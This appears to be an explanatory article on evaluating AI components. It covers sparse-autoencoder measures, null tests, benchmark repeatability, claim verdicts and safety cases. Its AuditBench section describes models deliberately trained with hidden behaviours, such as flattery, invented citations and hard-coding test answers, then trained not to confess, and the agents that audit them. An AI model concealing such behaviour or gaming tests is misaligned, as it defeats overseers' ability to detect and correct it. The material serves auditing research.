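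A perfect reconstruction can still use the wrong features. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty term is 3 + 4 = 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature. If the model formed this activation by combining two concepts, the SAE reconstructs it exactly but identifies neither concept.

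### The four usual measures

| Measure | How it works | Score for guessing or doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Compares the reconstructed activations with the originals | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing | A simple classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one feature or a few | 0.5 |
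| Causal editing | The evaluator changes some features and checks whether only the intended fact changes | About 0.5 |

The score for reconstruction is usually *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is only as accurate as always predicting the average activation.

For causal editing, an evaluator might replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it preserves all the other facts without changing the intended one.

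Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines. They don't use the dictionary directions.

### An experiment with known features

Researchers can test the feature claim by making artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They made the task easier for the SAEs in several ways, including giving them a dictionary with exactly 3,200 entries and the right number of active features.

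They tested four designs in a simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, and in a more realistic one, where some features were thousands of times as common as others. They measured how closely each true direction matched the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Design | True features recovered, equally common | True features recovered, unequal frequencies |
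|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the setting with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. An evaluator who saw only that number could not have known that TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. In the simpler setting, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with anything in its dictionary.

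The SAEs recovered mostly the most common features. At the experiment's range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot without learning the rest. The most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so TopK's result looks much better if each feature is weighted by how often it is active. It looks worse to someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the features for that behaviour might be among the 57% that TopK missed.

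Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Its advantage may not carry over to language models, where they found that TopK had the same problems as the other designs. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. On a separate artificial benchmark with related features, TopK again recovered them best, and the other designs again had good reconstruction but poor recovery.

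The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. It can't show what share of a real model's features an SAE finds, because that depends on whether the superposition hypothesis is true and how many features the model has.

### SAEs with parts frozen near random values

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a *null test*, a type of placebo control. They trained SAEs in which one part could learn little or nothing, and compared their scores with those of fully trained SAEs. If a measure shows whether an SAE has learned real features, the restricted SAEs should score much lower on it.

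They built three such versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder again learns as usual.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random values determine what each feature responds to. The SAE learns only the dictionary and how strong a response must be to count.

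The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, although most of its dictionary directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

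| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretability, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored about 0.87 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs and that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

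### What the null test rules out

The word "match" is too strong, because the quoted comparisons (0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72) each use whichever frozen version scored best on that measure. No single version came close on all of them. The frozen decoder scored well on probing but poorly on causal editing, where its 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing.

Fully trained SAEs also did significantly better in most of the paper's tests, which covered two language models and several designs. They did better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

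But the argument depends on how much of a good score an SAE can get without learning the part being tested, not on the two scores being equal. Guessing gives 0.50 in sparse probing, so the fully trained SAE gained 0.22 over guessing and the SAE with the frozen decoder gained 0.19, or 87% as much. A probing score of 0.69 therefore cannot show that an SAE's dictionary contains the model's own directions.

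The SAE that scored 0.69 had a frozen decoder but a trained encoder, and the encoder alone determines the probing score, so this result doesn't show how a random SAE would score. Freezing the encoder is a fairer null test for probing. The SAE with a frozen encoder gained 0.14 over guessing, 62% as much as the fully trained SAE. This is partly because some of its 73,728 features will track a given concept by luck, and the evaluator picks the best one.

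The same objection applies to automated interpretability. The score of 0.87 comes from a version with a trained encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so learning what to respond to seems to matter for this measure.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned in training, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but partial alignment could be enough for editing.

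A tighter limit required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, so its similarity to any direction perpendicular to the start could be at most 0.31. Causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops suggest that a dictionary close to random is enough for fairly high scores, as long as the encoder can adapt to it.

Causal editing had a further problem on the other layer and model they tested, a layer of Llama-3-8B. One frozen version failed completely there, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score equal to guessing, yet it scored 0.485 in causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Because a complete failure scored only about 0.04 below the fully trained SAE, a near tie in causal editing is little evidence that two versions work equally well.

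So the null test shows that high scores on these measures aren't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the model's real features. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions on the same data, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately.

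### Measures that separate trained SAEs from random ones

Other measures may better distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) proposes two for models that process images. Both start from photographs that people have labelled with concepts, such as whether a bird's breast is solid or spotted.

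MATCHScore measures how well the SAE's features reproduce the labels. For each concept, a program looks for a small group of features, usually up to three, such that at least one is active when the concept is present and none are active when it is absent. Using a group accounts for *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features.

A feature may match a label for the wrong reason, for instance because spotted birds often appear in front of leaves. The TAPAScore tests for this with pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator turned a solid breast into a spotted one, for example, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. The "spotted" features should switch on and the "solid" ones should switch off:

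TAPAScore = average change in the added concept − average change in the removed concept

Suppose that, in 100 such pairs, the "spotted" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, a net change of +0.55 per pair. The "solid" group switches on 10 times and off 50 times, a net change of −0.40 per pair. The score is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95 out of a possible 2. Features that respond at random should score about 0.

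Klotz and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. Both controls scored clearly lower than the trained SAEs on MATCHScore and almost zero on TAPAScore. Three existing measures did not reliably separate the trained SAEs from the controls, and one gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

They also found that larger dictionaries could improve the match with labels while reducing the TAPAScore. Even an untrained SAE matches labels better when its dictionary is larger, because it has more chances of a lucky match. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

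These results show that training gives an SAE something a good measure can detect. They don't fully address the null test, because an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with a frozen part. A soft-frozen SAE with a trained encoder might do well on both new measures, and Klotz and colleagues did not test one. Their measures also require labelled concepts and edited pairs, which would be harder to make for many concepts in text. Finally, an SAE that matches human labels has not necessarily found the model's own features, which may differ from human concepts.

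### Whether the scores are repeatable

A measure can also mislead if its results change from one run to the next. Chanin (2026) checked SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run results must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. If the same thresholds held for the SAEs in the null test, the 0.03 gap between trained and frozen versions would be detectable in a single run for interpretability but not for probing.

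These thresholds account only for variation between repeated tests of the same SAE, and retraining it adds more. The threshold for the causal editing score was 0.004, but the scores of the fully trained SAEs in the null test had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds. The difference between 0.73 and 0.72 therefore does not show which version is better.

Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. In sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored highest with each seed. A developer who ran that test with only one seed could easily credit a design change with an improvement that came from the seed.

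He next used artificial activations, where he could calculate how well each SAE matched the true features. On tasks that combined several features, sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 depending on how many SAE features the classifier could use. But in the simplest tasks with 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore help rank SAEs of quite different quality, but a near-perfect score does not show that an SAE closely matches the true features.

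Two other SAEBench tests, which remove selected features and measure the effect on classifiers, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the true match at its standard setting. With some settings, both scores fell during training. Chanin advises against using either test. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, though even that did not separate variants of one design well. He could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against true features, because both need real language.

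Automated interpretability scores also vary with the evaluator's choices of which texts to use, which model writes the descriptions and how to word them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied these choices for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the descriptions in four ways, and in every case the evaluator's choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design did. In one test on Pythia, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

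As with models and harnesses, such shares depend on what the researchers compare, in this case only three SAE designs for each language model. Their results on repeatability are harder to dismiss. They calculated

(variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

where the variance within a feature comes from repeating the test under different conditions. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores, and one near 0 means that the scores are mostly noise. In the same test on Pythia, the value was 0.86 when only the wording of the description changed but about 0 when the example texts changed.

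Average scores can hide this instability. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one draw of texts had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features to study may therefore be choosing features that scored well by chance. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and treating the scores as unreliable if the value described above is less than 0.5.

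Some variation in scores between collections of text may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to legal language should score differently on computer code. But such differences in content cannot easily explain why the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. The study used one model to do the scoring and tested one layer of each language model, so other set-ups might be more or less stable.

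An evaluator can avoid the written descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time on average across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.85. The people were the researchers themselves, and the SAEs came from a single small model. This test removes one source of variation, but it measures only whether people can recognise a pattern in a feature, not whether the model uses it.

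### Whether the tools help an auditor

An SAE might be useful even if its features aren't exactly the model's own, and one that finds real features might not help with a given job. The claim that an SAE is useful therefore needs its own test, preferably against simpler methods. Chanin cites two discouraging earlier studies. In one, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary ones. In the other, prompting controlled a model's behaviour better than changing its SAE features did.

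Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a job that matters for safety, finding out what is wrong with a model that won't admit it. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and trained in one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. For each behaviour they made four models by combining two choices:

- They taught the behaviour either through documents that describe it or through sample conversations that show it.
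- They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

This gave 56 target models. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in 12 of the 13 configurations. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent had 16 runs with each target in each configuration, or 896 runs per configuration.

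With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a *black-box* tool, meaning that it used only the target's inputs and outputs, and it had a second model write a wide variety of prompts. The five *white-box* tools, which read or change the target's internal activations, included an SAE. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

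| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Little change |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools helped with one type of target and hurt with two. Each row covers 14 models, and the four effects almost cancel out, so an overall average would suggest that the tools make no difference. Averaging over tools also hides that one white-box tool, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

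Black-box tools also did poorly on some targets. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The SAE gave little benefit on any of the four types, but it helped the agent considerably with one model. That model was sceptical of AI regulation, had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The agent identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better on the same model, with the agent succeeding 14 or 15 times.

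If the SAE made no difference, nine successes would split 8 to 1 or better in its favour less than 1% of the time. But with 56 models to choose from, the probability of at least one such result could be as high as 35%. The content of the features makes a real effect more likely than the 35% figure alone suggests. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop and adjust their tools. The result shows that an SAE *can* help an auditor, but it would be stronger evidence if they had not used the model in that way.

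### Why an informative tool may not help the agent

Some tools revealed relevant evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. It resembles the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produces in a policy. The researchers give three reasons for the tool-to-agent gap.

**The agent may use the tool too little or use it badly.** In two thirds of the runs where one black-box tool was available, the agent never called it. An automated version of the tool varied the prompts for the agent. On behaviours that this version reliably revealed, the agent with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

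**A noisy tool can distract the agent.** One tool gave the agent summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the target. Agents that read these summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions of their own. Half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, including suspicions that agents without the tool almost never raised. The tool for increasing honesty caused a similar problem, because targets often confessed to faults they didn't have.

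**The agent may see the evidence but not work out what it means, even when a correct guess would be easy to check.** One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

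Suppose an agent succeeds in 35% of runs with chat alone. Someone adds a tool that reveals useful evidence 90% of the time, but the agent uses it in only a third of runs. In those runs, the agent relies on the tool instead of its usual questions and interprets useful evidence correctly half the time. It then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of runs with the tool and 35% of the others, for an average of 38%. If it interprets the evidence correctly only a third of the time, the average falls to 33%, slightly below the 35% it achieved without the tool. The tool would score 90% in both cases if tested alone.

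If the agent does no better with a sparse autoencoder, the features may be uninformative, or the agent may be unable to use them. To find out, the evaluator can check whether the tool's output contained the relevant clue, whether the agent looked at it, and what the agent did next. A stronger agent or a human expert might get more from the same tool.

### Limits of the AuditBench results

The researchers planted each behaviour in its target with a small amount of focused training. Such training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually, which would make these models easier to audit than real ones. The original Llama model also had quirks, so the agent could report a real problem and still fail because the researchers had not planted it.

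All the main results come from one base model and one fairly small auditing agent. The results also include the six behaviours used to develop the tools. White-box tools helped most in a group of 14 models, six of which were development models, so some of that gain may come from fitting the tools to those cases.

The SAE result also depends on the set-up. Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, applied it to one layer and 50 general prompts, and had a language model filter the output. An SAE trained on the altered models, or prompts closer to the hidden behaviour, might have revealed more. They found that this SAE tool gave this agent little help overall, which does not show that SAEs are useless for auditing.

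AuditBench also doesn't show why the SAE helped when it did, because none of the 13 configurations gave the agent an SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder for comparison. If the agent had found the opposition to AI regulation just as often with one of those, the SAE would still have been useful, but not because it had learned the model's real features.

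## Combining the findings into a verdict on each claim

When an evaluator runs several tests on one part, the results are often mixed. An SAE, for example, may reconstruct a model's activations well but give an auditor little help. Each claim about the part needs its own verdict, because averaging the results into one grade would hide the same information that the overall score hid.

### Four verdicts

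The evaluator first sets a standard: how large an effect must be to count, and how much uncertainty is acceptable. Suppose the claim is that a part adds at least 2 points to a system's score, and the evaluator uses 95% confidence intervals. The possible verdicts are:

- *Supported*: the whole interval lies above 2 points.
- *Defeated*: the whole interval lies below 2 points.
- *Unresolved*: the interval includes 2 points.
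- *Untested*: no result bears on the claim. This includes a test that would probably have come out the same way whether the claim was true or false.

Reynolds labels each claim "supported", "defeated" or "unresolved", and counts missing evidence as unresolved. Keeping "untested" separate, as Zhu and Chang do in their claim ledger, makes it easier to decide what to do next, because an unresolved claim usually needs more data from the same test, while an untested claim needs a different test.

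Reynolds illustrates the verdicts with an invented law firm that wants an AI application to draft research memos. Lawyers review every memo, and the firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. A claim is supported if a 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3%, and defeated if a 95% lower bound is above 3%.

| Type of request | Defective memos after review | Bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
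|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a termination clause is enforceable | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice an employer must give | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Any request after a software update | None examined | None | Untested |

Adding irrelevant cases produced only one more defective memo, but that changed the verdict. With a tolerance of 4%, the results would have supported both claims about termination clauses, so the report should state the standard and the numbers alongside the verdict.

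If evaluators choose the standard after seeing the results, they can make almost any claim pass. Reynolds warns that they can also narrow a failed claim so that it passes. For example, a filter that fails to improve safety overall may seem to improve it on medical questions, especially if evaluators check twenty topics. He recommends writing down any narrower fallback claim before the test.

### "No effect found" and "effect shown to be small"

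A non-significant difference doesn't show that a part does nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration gives drug developers the same warning in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which explains that a trial may fail to find an effect simply because it included too few patients.

To show that an effect is small, the evaluator has to state what counts as small and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Statisticians call this *equivalence testing*. Suppose that a gain of less than 2 points is too small to matter. Four possible results of removing a part lead to different verdicts:

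| Measured gain from the part | 95% interval | "The part adds something" | "The part adds at least 2 points" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.9 to 3.9 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.4 | Unresolved | Defeated |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Supported | Defeated |
| 4.0 | 2.4 to 5.6 | Supported | Supported |

An interval from −1.9 to 3.9 means only that the evaluator found no effect. An interval from −1.0 to 1.4 also rules out a gain that matters. An interval from 0.4 to 1.6 shows an effect that is statistically significant but too small to matter.

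A narrow interval around zero is uninformative if the test could not have detected the part's contribution. Drug researchers can check for this by including a treatment already supported by good evidence. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from what is now the European Medicines Agency, describes trials that compare a new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If only the established drug beats the placebo, the new drug may be ineffective. If neither does, the trial may have been unable to detect a working drug.

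An evaluator can run a similar check by replacing a part with a perfect version of it. Suppose removing a safety filter doesn't change the score. The evaluator then replaces the filter with people who block every harmful answer. If the score still doesn't rise, the test cannot measure what a filter contributes, and the claim about the filter is untested.

### Two supported claims that do not connect

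Evidence for a headline claim may not support its parts, as the earlier example of the reward model and answer length showed. Evidence for the parts may also not support the headline claim. Reynolds calls this the *non-composition principle*: evidence for each of two inferences is not automatically evidence for the conclusion that combines them.

His main example concerns legal research. A language model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers reviewing memos from an application that searches for legal sources catch 99% of the invented citations. Someone might reason that 10% of drafts contain an error and lawyers miss 1% of errors, so only 0.1% of final memos will be wrong.

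But suppose the application fails to find a controlling case, one that decides the question, for 20% of requests. Nothing in the memo reveals the omission, and the lawyers' instructions don't tell them to search for missing cases. A fifth of the final memos are then seriously defective. Both original findings are still true, because the benchmark did not test searching and the review study counted only invented citations.

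Something similar has happened with real products. According to Reynolds, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found such errors in more than 17% of answers from tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

To check whether two studies connect, Reynolds compares five fields in the conclusion of one study and the starting point of the next. The same comparison is useful when someone infers from a reward model's benchmark accuracy that it will improve a policy:

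| Field | What must match | Possible mismatch for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, system or workflow | The developer's own reward model, then one built from another base model |
| Population | The kinds of cases and how the researchers chose them | Answers in a benchmark, then answers the policy writes |
| Conditions | Prompts, tools, settings and procedures | Choosing among finished answers, then reinforcement learning |
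| Outcome | The quantity measured | Share of pairs ranked correctly, then share of problems solved |
| Period | Versions and dates | The policy at the start of training, then the policy near the end |

A mismatch means the studies do not yet connect, a failure Reynolds calls *spurious adjacency*. A further study can sometimes link them. In the legal example, the firm could have experts list the controlling cases for each request and check the final memos for omissions.

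The combined conclusion can be wrong even when all five fields match. Suppose reviewers check 100 memos from each of two systems. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts, and the weaker system produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If that rate applied to each system, we would expect reviewers to miss 1 defective draft from the stronger system and 4 from the weaker one.

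However, the stronger system's defects are mostly omitted cases, which reviewers find hard to spot, while the weaker system's are mostly invented citations, which they easily catch. Reviewers catch 6 of the stronger system's 10 defects and 39 of the weaker system's 40. The stronger system's final memos therefore contain 4 defects and the weaker system's contain 1, the opposite of what was predicted.

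If reviewers never introduce new defects, the correct calculation is

P(final defect | system) = P(draft defect | system) × P(reviewer misses it | draft defect, system)

With the stronger system's own miss rate of 0.40, this gives 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, whereas the average miss rate of 0.10 gives 0.01. The average would be safe to use only if both systems had the same miss rate. Reynolds calls this problem a *transmission failure*, because the studies connect but their support does not carry over. It can also happen when two studies share data or use related models, so that their errors are not independent.

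This could be seen as just another mismatch, because "draft defect" covers both omissions and invented citations. Reynolds accepts that if the records gave the type of defect, anyone comparing them could spot the mismatch. But someone must first know enough about legal work to realise that the type matters. Finding a transmission failure therefore usually takes an expert, even though a clerk can compare the five fields.

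Studies can also be useful together without forming a chain. If the firm measures defects in its own final memos, it no longer needs the benchmark result to predict them. Reynolds calls this *replacement*. Retraining a policy without its reward model likewise replaces the benchmark result as evidence for a contribution claim. It measures the contribution directly, whatever the reward model's benchmark accuracy, but it doesn't show that benchmark accuracy predicts contributions in general.

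### Whether Kane's theory already covers this

In the educational researcher Michael Kane's influential theory, justifying a use of test scores means making an argument and supporting each of its inferences and assumptions. A critic might say that the non-composition principle adds nothing, because a complete argument of this kind would already include the assumption that two studies connect.

Reynolds agrees that Kane's theory has room for these assumptions, but replies that Kane, in saying a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, assumes that the links form a chain. In AI evaluation, different organisations often produce the studies, and someone else assembles them later. For example, a developer tests the model, while only the law firm can observe its own requests and reviews. Whoever assembles the argument can look for unwritten assumptions by comparing the five fields.

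If this reply succeeds, the audit is a practical aid, not a new theory of validity, and its value depends on whether evaluators who use it catch more errors. Reynolds has not shown that they do. His legal results are invented, and he suggests a study comparing decisions made with and without the audit.

Even when several claims connect, the whole argument is usually less certain than any one of them. If an argument needs three claims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of all three is 0.73 if they are independent and could be as low as 0.7 if they are not. Gilda and Gilda recommend treating such an argument as no more reliable than its weakest claim, which here gives only an upper limit of 0.9.

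Verdicts can also go out of date. Gilda and Gilda propose giving each result an expiry date, perhaps weeks away for crowd workers' ratings and months away for a controlled study with people. Expired evidence would leave a claim "uncertain, not disproved". Reynolds instead reopens a claim when something relevant changes, such as the model or its prompts. Reopening after a change suits most component claims, because replacing one part can change what another contributes. An expiry date is still useful for benchmark results, because benchmark questions can leak into training data.

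### How strict the standard should be

Drug regulators have long had to decide what a company can claim about the parts of an overall result. Many trials use a *composite endpoint*, which counts a patient as having had an event if any one of several outcomes occurs, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death. Combining outcomes gives researchers more events to analyse, so a smaller trial can detect an effect.

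Suppose a drug reduces the combined rate of "death or liver transplantation", but few patients in the trial died. EMEA would keep deaths in the endpoint but would not let the company imply that the drug reduces them, because almost all the evidence comes from transplants. Aguirre Davila (2025), in *HCE*, quotes a newer European text that still requires the data to clearly support any effect on a component that appears in the product information.

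The FDA recommends always examining the components, and it lets a company report them without a statistical correction if the company only wants to describe an effect it has already demonstrated. If the company wants to claim a further effect on one component, it should plan that test in advance and correct for the number of tests. Otherwise, it should not present the component result on the drug's label as statistically established.

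As with scores on many subjects, a company that can choose which result to advertise must correct for having run several tests. If it may claim success only when every test succeeds, it has no such choice and needs no correction, but success becomes harder. If two independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that both do so is 64%.

By the same rule, an AI developer who plans to announce whichever of ten parts seems to help should correct for ten tests. If the developer will announce a method only when both its parts pass, they don't need to correct, but they should run larger tests.

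The total can also improve while an important component gets worse. EMEA suggests calculating in advance how large a harm the trial could rule out. For a safety score that covers rude language and help with weapons, the developer could state beforehand that the test must be able to rule out a drop of more than 1 point on weapons.

The closest parallel to testing a contribution claim is testing a combination of drugs. The FDA's *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) strongly recommends, where feasible, a randomised trial that compares the combination with each drug alone and with standard care. This resembles testing a system with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. The guidance generally treats published summary results from other trials only as a source of hypotheses, a rule that would exclude many comparisons between a developer's new system and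 leaderboard scores. It allows exceptions, for example when researchers have detailed data on comparable patients and expect a large effect. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026.

A *safety case* takes a different approach. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and rail transport, and AI researchers have proposed them for advanced models. One common format has three elements:

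- Claims, such as "this assistant will not give anyone effective help with building a weapon". Smaller claims support the main one, for example that the model refuses most such requests and that a filter catches the rest.
- Arguments, which explain why the smaller claims, if true, would establish the main claim.
- Evidence, such as test results, attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, and records of real use.

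The format shows how the claims connect, so reviewers can check those connections for the failures that Reynolds describes. In this example, the argument works only if the filter catches the requests that get past the model. A filter that catches 99% of ordinary requests may catch a much smaller share of those. A safety case can also use evidence that doesn't fit a statistical test, such as an explanation of why a certain attack is impossible.

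The safety case format sets no limit on how often a false claim will pass. The people who write a safety case usually want approval for their system, and they can choose evidence that favours it. Drug regulators' rules control that choice but give less guidance on how to connect different kinds of evidence. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by laying out the claims in a safety case and planning a test, with its own standard, for each claim that a test can settle.

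Such a strict standard would slow down exploratory research. Suppose researchers try 100 changes to a system, and only 10 help. With a 2.5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, they would find about 8 useful changes and 2 useless ones. If they accept a 10% chance of a false positive, they would find about 9 useful changes and 9 useless ones. When a follow-up test takes little effort, missing fewer good ideas may be worth the extra false leads.

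The FDA does not ask for corrections on exploratory outcomes, because researchers generally don't base conclusions on those outcomes. For tests meant only to flag possible harms from a drug, EMEA considers corrections counterproductive because they could hide a real one. By the same reasoning, evidence that a component may be dangerous can justify further investigation even when it is too weak to establish the danger.

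The argument against a lower standard is that people usually end up treating exploratory findings as established. Other researchers cite them, and companies put them in announcements. In the example with 100 changes, half the findings under the looser rule are false. The useless changes that pass also tend to be the ones with the luckiest results, so their reported gains are too large.

Researchers can partly satisfy both sides by using the looser rule to choose what to retest and the stricter rule to choose what to claim. The retest must use new data. Retesting is often cheaper in AI research than in medicine, although repeating a large training run can still be expensive. When a full test is too expensive, Reynolds recommends a smaller study and a narrower claim.

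### An audit of a safety method

Suppose a company announces a method that raised its assistant's safety score from 70 to 80. The company credits a new reward model that "recognises harmful answers" and a filter that "detects harmful intent". The filter blocks an answer when a detector finds certain SAE features in the model's activations.

In this invented example, the new system differs from the old one only in these two parts. The score is the percentage of test prompts that produce no harmful answer, and a blocked answer counts as safe. The auditor has these results:

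| Version | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Old system | 70 |
| New system without the reward-training stage | 73 |
| New system with random rewards | 78 |
| New system without the filter | 79.5 |
| Complete new system | 80 |

Each score combines several training runs, and the standard error of the difference between any two is 1.2 points. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.4 points on either side of the difference. Before the test, the auditor decided that a part must add at least 2 points to be worth including.

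The detector has its own test of 1,000 cases, half of them harmful, and classifies 95% correctly. A second version, in which random values determine what the SAE's features respond to, classifies 94% of another 1,000 cases correctly.

| Claim | Result and 95% interval | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new system scores higher than the old one | +10 (7.6 to 12.4) | Supported | Repeat with prompts from another source |
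| The reward-training stage adds at least 2 points to the complete system | +7 (4.6 to 9.4) | Supported | Repeat with another base model |
| The stage helps only because of the information in the rewards | With random rewards it still adds 5 (2.6 to 7.4) | Defeated | Find out what else in the stage raises the score |
| The information in the rewards adds something | +2 (−0.4 to 4.4) | Unresolved | Compare real with shuffled rewards, using about three times as much data |
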